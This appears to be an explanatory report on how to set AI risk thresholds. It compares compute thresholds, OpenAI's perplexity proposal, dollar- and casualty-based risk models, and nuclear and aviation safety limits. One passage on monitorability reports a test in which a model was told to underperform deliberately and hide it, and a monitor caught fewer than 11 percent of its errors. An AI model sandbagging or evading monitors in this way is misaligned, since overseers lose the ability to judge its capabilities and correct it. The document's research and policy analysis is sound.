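The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and takes on extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The threshold can misclassify models in either direction, so the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

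California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In California, a model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and its developer must publish certain information when releasing it. The developer must write a safety framework only if it also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York also uses the threshold to determine which models its law covers. None of the three laws forbids a model just for exceeding a compute threshold.

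The model in the example, at 3.6 × 10^25, is over the European threshold and under both American ones. Microsoft's model is over the European threshold on either estimate, but whether it is a frontier model in California depends on the factor of two, which Microsoft could resolve from its records but outsiders can't.

### The same ability for fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when a legislature sets its threshold will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A model with that ability would then be far below the American threshold and just above the European one. After a third year it would be below both.

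Legislators could lower the figure every year to keep up, but they would need to know how fast efficiency is improving. After two years, the right figure would be 2.5 × 10^25 if efficiency doubled each year and 4 × 10^24 if it improved fivefold each year, a more than sixfold difference. A figure that falls this fast would also cover smaller and smaller developers. The European Commission can change its figure, while in California a state department reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes.

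Training compute also doesn't always increase with capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. A compute threshold set between the two would have triggered safeguards for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5.

Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports a similar comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees in October that the company had built a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute. (A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained further to reason or hold a conversation.) Suleyman was praising his own company's work, and nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed the compute figure. If it is right, a compute threshold could apply to one of two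 equally strong base models and not to the other.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, so they favour using it only to decide which models to examine further. Errors matter less at that stage because a false alarm leads to a test rather than a ban.

Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and that a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million. If 30 models exceed the compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones, testing only those 30 would find the four for $15 million. No other measure that a developer can state before training would narrow the set of models to test so cheaply. The threshold also spares nearly all small developers from testing, because they cannot afford enough chips to reach it.

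A training-compute filter can miss a dangerous model if someone trained it with unusually efficient methods or made a small model imitate the answers of a large one. As efficiency improves, the filter will miss more of the dangerous models. It therefore needs to be paired with another way to identify them, such as the Commission's power to designate a model. Compute is also a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, since two models trained with equal compute might be good at quite different things.

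Anthropic tried to correct for the drift in its 2023 policy by using effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional compute. To work out how much to add, a developer has to compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same quality of prediction. Perplexity measures that quality, so a regulator might prefer to set the threshold on perplexity directly.

### What perplexity measures

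A base model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to about −3.32, so the log-perplexity is 3.32 ÷ 4 = 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Lower values mean better prediction, so a perplexity limit is a floor that a model must not go below.

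Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss that a developer already tracks during pretraining. Alder could watch it fall daily and could usually forecast its final value from smaller runs. If the limit were 0.70, Alder could stop a run at 0.71, whereas the results of a test on the finished model would come too late to stop the run.

### OpenAI's published values

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He calls it the main way the company has measured progress in pretraining, and he published values that developers normally keep secret. The perplexities in the table are calculated from his logarithms.

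| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cyber and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI does not name | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
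| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative ones |

Between 0.99 and 0.76, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token rises only from about 37 to 47 percent, but Pachocki argues that gains of this size have brought entirely new abilities, and that perplexity stays informative when ordinary tests don't. The tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would have been pointless for the earlier models.

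Perplexity also reflects efficiency improvements that a compute count misses. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it has recently done in mathematics. The compute needed for a given ability might then fall far faster than threefold a year. A compute threshold set in law would be out of date almost immediately, while a perplexity limit would take each advance into account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing development. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called it a natural measure to track and set limits on.

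Microsoft's model gives some support to this preference. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Suleyman put the log-perplexity of a model he calls MAI-2 Base at 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base is probably the model he described to employees in October. If it is, and if he was right about the compute, the two models would fall on the same side of a perplexity threshold, but a compute threshold might separate them.

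But Sol was a finished product that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, while Microsoft had not yet completed the further training of its model in mid-October. Perplexity is closer to a measure of what a model could become than of what it can already do. It can therefore provide a warning before anyone has drawn out the model's abilities, but it doesn't show which attacks the model could already carry out.

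### Three years in which the number hardly moved

Pachocki admits that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining, especially the gains from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI's models show that this omission is large. thezvi points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, and METR's 50 percent time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to more than three hours for GPT-5.

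In July 2025, in the middle of this flat stretch, OpenAI first treated a system as High capability in biology. A perplexity threshold that GPT-4 did not trigger would probably not have been triggered by that system either.

Part of the flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published values don't correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data is fairly small. Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would miss the gains from longer reasoning, which improves a model's answers without changing how well its base model predicts a given text.

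A limit on perplexity would make this omission more serious. Developers now try to lower perplexity because doing so makes their models better. Under a limit of 0.70, however, Alder could stop pretraining at 0.71 and spend the rest of its budget on teaching the model to reason. The model's score on the 50 waterworks tasks might then climb from 20 to 36 while its perplexity stayed above the limit.

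### Abilities that nobody predicted from the values

Alder's experts could connect a score of 35 tasks with a real danger, but no comparable estimate exists for a log-perplexity of 0.70. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that abilities in cyber and mathematics would appear at the values they did, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's scale.

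Pachocki would answer that this ignorance is the reason to use perplexity. Developers can write a test for virology because they already fear biological weapons, but they can't write one for an ability that nobody has thought of. With a general measure, they at least get a warning that something new may be coming. The argument is persuasive if crossing the limit requires a developer to stop and look for new dangers, but much weaker if the limit is supposed to show that models that haven't crossed it are safe.

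The correlation may also be looser than the table suggests. thezvi asks how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity and how much from the models' general improvement over time. Three or four values, each matched with an ability after the event, cannot separate these effects. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

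A drop in log-perplexity is hard to interpret because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Suppose a perfect model would still have a log-perplexity of 0.60 on OpenAI's code. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would then halve the avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If this floor were 0.30 instead, the same drop would cut the avoidable error by only about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Even if a safety margin of 0.05 is generous today, it could therefore be far too small later.

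### One text, different numbers

Different companies' models split the same text into tokens differently, and this alone can change how they compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

Suppose OpenAI's method splits a file into 1,000 tokens, and the negative logarithms of a model's probabilities add up to 800. The log-perplexity is 800 divided by 1,000, or 0.80. A rival's model has the same total of 800 for the file but splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.64, low enough to cross a limit of 0.70. A developer could also avoid crossing the limit by using longer tokens. If the file had only 900 tokens, the log-perplexity would be 0.89.

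Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the size of the file. If the file has 4,000 bytes, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte, as they should. This would correct for differences in tokens but not for the choice of text. OpenAI measured its values on its internal codebase, where a model trained mainly on code would look more advanced than one trained mainly on scientific papers, even if the second model were more dangerous in biology. Pachocki himself says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI had trained them on. A common standard would need several kinds of text, and someone would have to decide how much each counts.

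### A first limit that depends on monitoring

In an essay, Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. On 30 November, OpenAI included such limits in its proposal to restrict how far AI may exceed human abilities. It calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. The condition for crossing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

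The two parts of the proposal suit each other. Better monitoring could help with many dangers, including unforeseen ones. A filter on virology questions is a sensible response to a threshold for biological weapons, but it would do nothing about a danger no one has foreseen. Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and Pachocki gives a successor to this kind of monitoring as an example of a sufficient advance. He expects current methods of auditing to get worse as models become more aware of tests and training.

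Monitorability would need its own threshold, which would have the same difficulties as the others. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. Astra would fail by a wide margin if the threshold required catching 90 percent in that test, but it might do far better if developers could run the test without telling the model to hide anything. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later proposal gives no number for the first limit either, and OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will always take some judgement.

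### Who could check the values

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of the training data. If OpenAI published the code, future models might train on it, and their perplexity would fall without any real improvement. Microsoft reported a comparable figure for its own model, but it could do so only because it had OpenAI's permission, access to the test text and the same way of splitting it into tokens.

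A public body such as AISI could hold secret texts and run each developer's base model on them. This would cost much less than a laboratory trial because it only requires processing text. But the body would need access to the base model, which companies rarely release, and some assurance that the developer went on to use that same model. It could also check the developer's claimed compute against records of chip use, and a large unexplained gap between the claim and the records would be a reason to look further.

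Until then, thezvi thinks it would be enough for each company to publish its own series, even if nobody can compare the numbers across companies. A series would show whether progress in pretraining is speeding up, as OpenAI's did in 2026, but it could not support a common limit. thezvi wants Anthropic to publish next but expects it to wait until at least 14 December, because securities law restricts what the company can say so soon after its stock market listing. Anthropic has also said it prefers tests of capability.

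## Risk thresholds stated in probability and harm

Training compute and perplexity are easy to measure, but Alder can't work out from either how much harm to expect from a model. A risk threshold limits the harm directly by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of damage. Alder might decide, for example, that its model must lead to no more than one extra successful attack on a waterworks every ten years.

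### Starting from the acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use it to help set their capability thresholds. This requires a risk model, which traces the steps by which an AI model's capability could lead to harm. The company uses it to look for the capability at which risk would exceed the acceptable level, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back within it.

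Suppose beginners would use Alder's model in 40 attacks on waterworks a year. A limit of one extra success in ten years allows 0.1 a year, so no more than one attempt in 400 may succeed. Alder put the start of the danger at 35 tasks, where its experts expect half of all attempts to succeed. Without safeguards, that means 20 successful attacks a year, 200 times the limit, so Alder's protections would have to stop 99.5 percent of them. Suppose the experts also think that one attempt in 400 would succeed with a model that solves 25 tasks. The risk then reaches the limit at 25 tasks, where Alder planned to act, so the planned safety margin of ten tasks no longer exists.

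One reason to begin with a risk threshold is that a company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. Measuring harms in a common unit also lets the company check that it isn't guarding far more strictly against one danger than against another that is just as bad. Regulators can use a risk threshold to limit harm without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers regulators the most legitimate body to set the threshold.

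The paper nevertheless argues against basing decisions on risk estimates alone. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst dangers are rare events or ones nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Choosing the limit is hard too, because someone has to weigh deaths against scientific advances.

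A company that wants to release its model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of some disaster and the honest estimate is 2 percent, lowering each of two uncertain inputs by a third brings the result down to 0.9 percent. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that none of them estimates the total.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes that, for now, an estimate above the limit should lead to a warning to the board or regulator, or to further tests, without automatically blocking a release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance takes away.

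### Numerical limits for reactors and aircraft

Nuclear engineers estimate a reactor's core damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to seriously damage the fuel. US regulators use one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. Operating records alone can hardly show that a design meets this benchmark, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident.

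Engineers therefore work from events that happen more often, such as pump failures and power cuts, for which they have data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It uses fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first fault through the success or failure of each safety system.

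In 1978 a review group appointed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the approach useful but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Such estimates can go wrong when failures share a hidden cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flooded room, both fail about one time in 1,000. An analyst who overlooks the shared cause will underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by about a factor of ten, however good the data on each pump.

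In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with faults in aircraft systems causing roughly a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in ten million flight hours for all such faults together. Regulators then assumed a round number of about 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure per aircraft and divided the target by 100 to get one in a billion.

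The British nuclear regulator uses two limits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An operator could therefore have to spend $3 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm. British regulators have compared such limits with the risks people accept in everyday activities like driving. These comparisons help show what people tolerate, but engineers still have to calculate whether a particular plant meets the limits.

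*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer that applied the same limit separately to each of ten dangers would be accepting a total risk of up to ten times that limit.

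The engineering methods are hard to apply to AI because they depend on identifying most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. Attackers also look for ways around a safeguard, so a filter may not keep the failure rate it had in tests.

### One attack pathway in dollars

Anterola and colleagues try to put a figure on cyber attacks all the same. For each type of attack, or pathway, their model can be written as

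extra harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. The factor s adjusts for how the developer releases the model and equals 1 for a public service.

One of their ten pathways is ransomware against large organisations, in which criminals take over a network and demand money. Without AI, the model assumes 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each:

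50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

With a public model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, it assumes 10 percent more attempts. It gives these extra 5,000 attempts a 60 percent chance of success, because Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs:

$100 billion + (5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million) = $112 billion

The extra harm is therefore $12 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare such results with a reference figure of $1 billion a year. They took the $1 billion from California's law, which applies it to a single incident.

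They also estimate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack, from breaking in to collecting the money. This gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of their first estimate of 60 percent. They don't resolve the difference, and they use the higher figure in their totals. The table shows how much that choice affects the results.

| Release | Factor s | Extra harm at 60% success | Extra harm at 8.4% success |
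|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $12 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $0.92 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.02 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

If the $1 billion limit applied to this pathway alone, the filtered service would be far over it on the first estimate and just under it on the second. The result depends nearly as much on the assumption that AI does not help the criminals who already make 50,000 attempts. If AI raised their success rate to 60 percent too, the extra harm from a public service would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

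Anterola and colleagues state repeatedly that the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose values for attempts, success rates and damage so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of yearly cybercrime damage, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The release factors have no outside source, and nobody has measured whether vetting customers cuts this kind of harm to 0.9 percent of its level with public access.

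The conclusion that a public service exceeds the $1 billion limit is more robust than the conclusion that a service for vetted customers stays below it. Across all ten pathways, the extra harm from a public service is $67.9 billion. It stays above the limit with the lowest estimate of cybercrime damage, and also if better defences cancel out all the extra phishing and other low-skill attacks. The total for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, which would exceed the limit if vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as assumed.

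The result for public services is so robust partly because the $1 billion limit is so low. Even with a model that never finishes the simulated attack, the total is about $50 billion, nearly all of it from low-skill crime. Much weaker models than Mythos Preview would therefore have exceeded the limit, so a developer can't use it to detect when a new danger has emerged.

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can finish the simulated attack at all, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figures. Each model would get a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success in ten runs puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent, so a single lucky run is enough to trigger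 the rule. A model that finishes 5 percent of runs would trigger it in about 40 percent of ten-run tests. Requiring two successes would cut this to about 9 percent.

### Why biology has no figure

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They find that they can't fill in its values because sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen. There is no useful count of attempts, no record of how often a complete attack succeeds, and only a hypothetical number of casualties. Analysts can correct a bad estimate of cyber risk as they learn more about real break-ins, but they have no comparable record for correcting estimates of biological risk.

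An attack also has to succeed at several stages, and AI may help much more with some than with others. Suppose an attack has two stages that mainly require information, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and three that require practical skill, each with a 10 percent chance. The whole attack succeeds 0.025 percent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each information stage to 90 percent, the overall chance roughly triples, but only to 0.08 percent. If AI also raises the chance at each practical stage to 30 percent, the overall chance rises to 2.2 percent. A forecast therefore depends mostly on the practical stages. An attacker who has several ways to complete one of them has a better chance than this calculation gives.

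No existing test combines coverage of the whole chain, room for better models to score higher, and support from several independent groups. Anthropic's small trials with people come closest. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of a warning level of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether these differences are real. Gupta and colleagues report a higher figure for Opus 4, which may come from a different trial or scoring method.

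Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold would require rather than giving a number. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, with a range for their uncertainty, and many computer simulations would combine the estimates. The threshold might apply if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations and the gains came in the hard practical stages. Nobody has yet published the estimates this method needs.

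### Two ways to build a risk model

Anterola and colleagues took their basic structure from Murray and colleagues, whose full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.

2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage.

3. Estimate the harm without AI.

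4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that might show how much a model helps.

5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.

6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk.

The experts give a most likely value and a range, and the last step draws random values from these ranges many times. Anterola and colleagues have so far skipped this step and used single figures. In the ransomware example, suppose the 60 percent and 8.4 percent success rates are equally likely to be right. The average extra harm from a filtered service is then about $3.8 billion, which looks clearly too high, but a decision-maker also needs to know that half of the draws fall below the $1 billion limit.

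In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that developers use Bayesian networks to set cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the others linked to it. Their case study is phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing and personal and help criminals send more of them, but it can also help defenders.

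An invented example shows why the links matter. Half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. An attacker must first break in and then spread through the company's computers. Each step succeeds 80 percent of the time against weak defences and 20 percent against strong ones. Each step therefore has an average success rate of 50 percent, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25 percent chance of a complete attack. The true figure is 34 percent, because an attacker who breaks in has probably found a weak company and is likely to succeed again. A Bayesian network also lets Alder update the estimates after learning that a break-in has worked. The probability that the company is weak rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the chance that the attacker will spread rises from 50 to 68 percent.

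Murray and colleagues' method can also produce the 34 percent if experts estimate the probability of the second step for attackers who have completed the first. A network's advantage is that it shows why the steps are connected and can take in new evidence at any point, but it requires many estimates. An outcome that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A network therefore seems worth the work for phishing, where new evidence arrives constantly, but less so for biological weapons, where most of its probabilities would come from the same few experts' guesses.

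Both methods are hard to validate because there is little data on harm that AI has actually caused. Supporters of both approaches worked together on Jackson and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts and reports no consensus on the best method. The EU's code of practice nevertheless tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, without defining that term.

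### How developers scored on stating a tolerance

A risk model can show whether a company is within its risk limit only if the company has set one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether each framework states the maximum risk the company will accept. Meta scored highest on this criterion with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10 percent.

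None of the 12 frameworks states its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none explains how it chose what to tolerate. Some describe the severity. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a company that accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of such a disaster accepts 1,000 times as much risk as one that accepts a 0.001 percent chance, and outsiders can't tell from these documents which level is closer to what a developer accepts. The frameworks also lack measurable targets for safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get past the filters may succeed.

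The assessors scored documents, so a company with good private practices could score badly. The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement and on a demanding standard from older industries. The assessors work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that develops risk models and helped G42 write its framework. Three of them also helped write Murray and colleagues' method, so they have some interest in finding that developers need more numbers. However, the finding that no framework gives a probability is easy to check and matches what Collman and colleagues found in an earlier set of five frameworks.

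### False precision and hidden judgements

Critics can fairly object that a figure like $12 billion looks like a measurement but is mostly a guess. The Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty even though its analysts had data on real pumps and valves. AI developers have much less data and more reason to want a low estimate. A false number could do more harm than admitting ignorance if it led a regulator to stop asking questions.

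The reply is that a capability threshold depends on the same guess without stating it. When Alder chose a threshold of 35 tasks, it implicitly accepted some number of successful attacks, but nobody could challenge that number because nobody had worked it out. Stelling and colleagues argue similarly that real companies set a risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, even if they never state one. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than one that uses a word like "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the people who built it know they have to revise it.

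That last argument works only for large errors. An extra $12 billion would be 2.4 percent of yearly cybercrime damage, too little to notice when estimates of the total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The reply is stronger on the choice of a threshold, since no company can choose one without some view of the harm it would allow. But this doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and measuring whether a model solves 35 tasks is still much more reliable than forecasting attacks. This supports using risk estimates to choose the threshold and tests to decide whether a model has crossed it.

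Companies can also avoid claiming more precision than they have by sorting risks into broad bands that span orders of magnitude, another method that Murray and colleagues describe. Alder could report that it expects between one and ten extra attacks a year, which would show that it exceeds a limit of 0.1. If the range includes the limit, the calculation can at least show which input to measure next. For the services that Anterola and colleagues would restrict to vetted customers, one such input is how often criminals pass the vetting. An auditor could begin to measure this by applying under false identities.

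## Trigger rules in reactors, banks and hospitals

Nuclear plants, banks and hospitals have used trigger rules for decades, leaving a long record of when such rules work and how they fail. Alder has the same problems as a reactor operator, who has to allow for instrument errors; a bank regulator, who has to act on a figure that may come too late; and a hospital that buys an alarm its maker calibrated on other hospitals' patients.

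### Limits for a reactor

The operator of a US nuclear plant must analyse how the plant would behave in various accidents, and this safety analysis determines the plant's operating limits. For example, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit, according to training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator proposes the limits, but they take effect only once the NRC approves them as part of the plant's licence, whereas an AI developer needs no such approval for its thresholds.

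The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a rule usually cited as 10 CFR 50.36, covers several kinds of limit, of which these matter most here:

- A safety limit protects a physical barrier that holds in radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. It may not restart until the NRC authorises it.
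- A limiting safety system setting is the value at which automatic equipment acts. The operator must choose it so that the equipment corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit.
- A limiting condition for operation is the least that the equipment must be able to do for the plant to run safely. If the plant falls short, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy that the licence permits.

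The remedy often has a deadline. A plant might have two independent sets of pumps and pipes that spray water to cool the containment building after an accident. The NRC explained in a letter to operators that the limiting conditions generally require both sets to work, so that a single failure cannot remove the protection. If one set breaks down, the plant can keep running on the other only for a limited time, because a second failure would leave it with neither. This limit was 72 hours for one type of plant, and the NRC prepared a change that would extend it to seven days. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face break-in, when it gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false or pause the work.

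### A trip setting at North Anna

A trip is an automatic shutdown. The highest safe trip setting is the analytical limit, which is the value at which the safety analysis assumes the reactor will trip, minus the uncertainty of the instruments. Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) works this out for a plant in Virginia. One of the trips guards against high pressure in the cooling system, which normally runs at 2,235 psi. The analytical limit is 2,391.3 psi and the uncertainty is 20.9 psi:

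2,391.3 − 20.9 = 2,370.4 psi

Dominion, the plant's operator, calculated the uncertainty from two groups of errors. The first is 19.11 psi and comes mostly from the sensor. The second is 8.29 psi and comes from electronics that technicians check in routine tests. Independent errors are unlikely to be at their worst at the same moment, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives about 20.8 psi, which is close to Dominion's figure, while simply adding the errors would give 27.4 psi.

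The actual setting is 2,360 psi, which leaves another 10.4 psi to spare. It is also 100 psi above the top of the normal operating range, so ordinary fluctuations will not shut down the plant. Dominion can leave this much room on both sides because its instruments' uncertainty is less than 1 percent of the limit. By comparison, Alder's latest time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

Dominion has also moved its threshold, raising the analytical limit from 2,381.3 to 2,391.3 psi in an earlier revision of the document. With the same uncertainty, a setting of 2,360 psi would have had only 0.4 psi to spare under the old limit. The document records both values and identifies the analysis behind the new one, so an inspector can check whether the change was justified or just convenient. Outsiders could not make that check when Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons.

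The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for calculating setpoints. The allowance for each random error must cover it with 95 percent probability at a 95 percent confidence level. An operator with too little data for this must use a cautious upper bound and record its basis. An AI developer whose tests include only a few long tasks could do the same.

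### When instruments drift

A correct setting can become wrong as an instrument ages. NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* describes a review of all the incident reports that US plants filed from 1976 to 1978. A tenth of the reports, an average of 258 a year, concerned settings that had drifted outside permitted limits.

The NRC nevertheless judged the effect on safety to be very small. Plants have several instruments for each danger, often measuring different things, and technicians find and correct drift in regular checks. Pressure and similar quantities also change so fast in a serious accident that a small error hardly delays the trip. If pressure rose by 20 psi a second, an instrument that had drifted by 10 psi would trip the reactor half a second late. The judgement was qualitative, and the NRC acknowledged as a weakness that identical instruments under the same conditions may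 drift together.

Errors in AI tests cause much longer delays. If Alder's estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5 and ability doubles every four months, the alarm will come more than five months late. Using several tests also protects Alder less, because the same poor prompting could lower the scores on all of them.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The automatic triggers initially worked. As pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down within seconds.

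The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not realise that cooling water was escaping through it. About half of the core melted.

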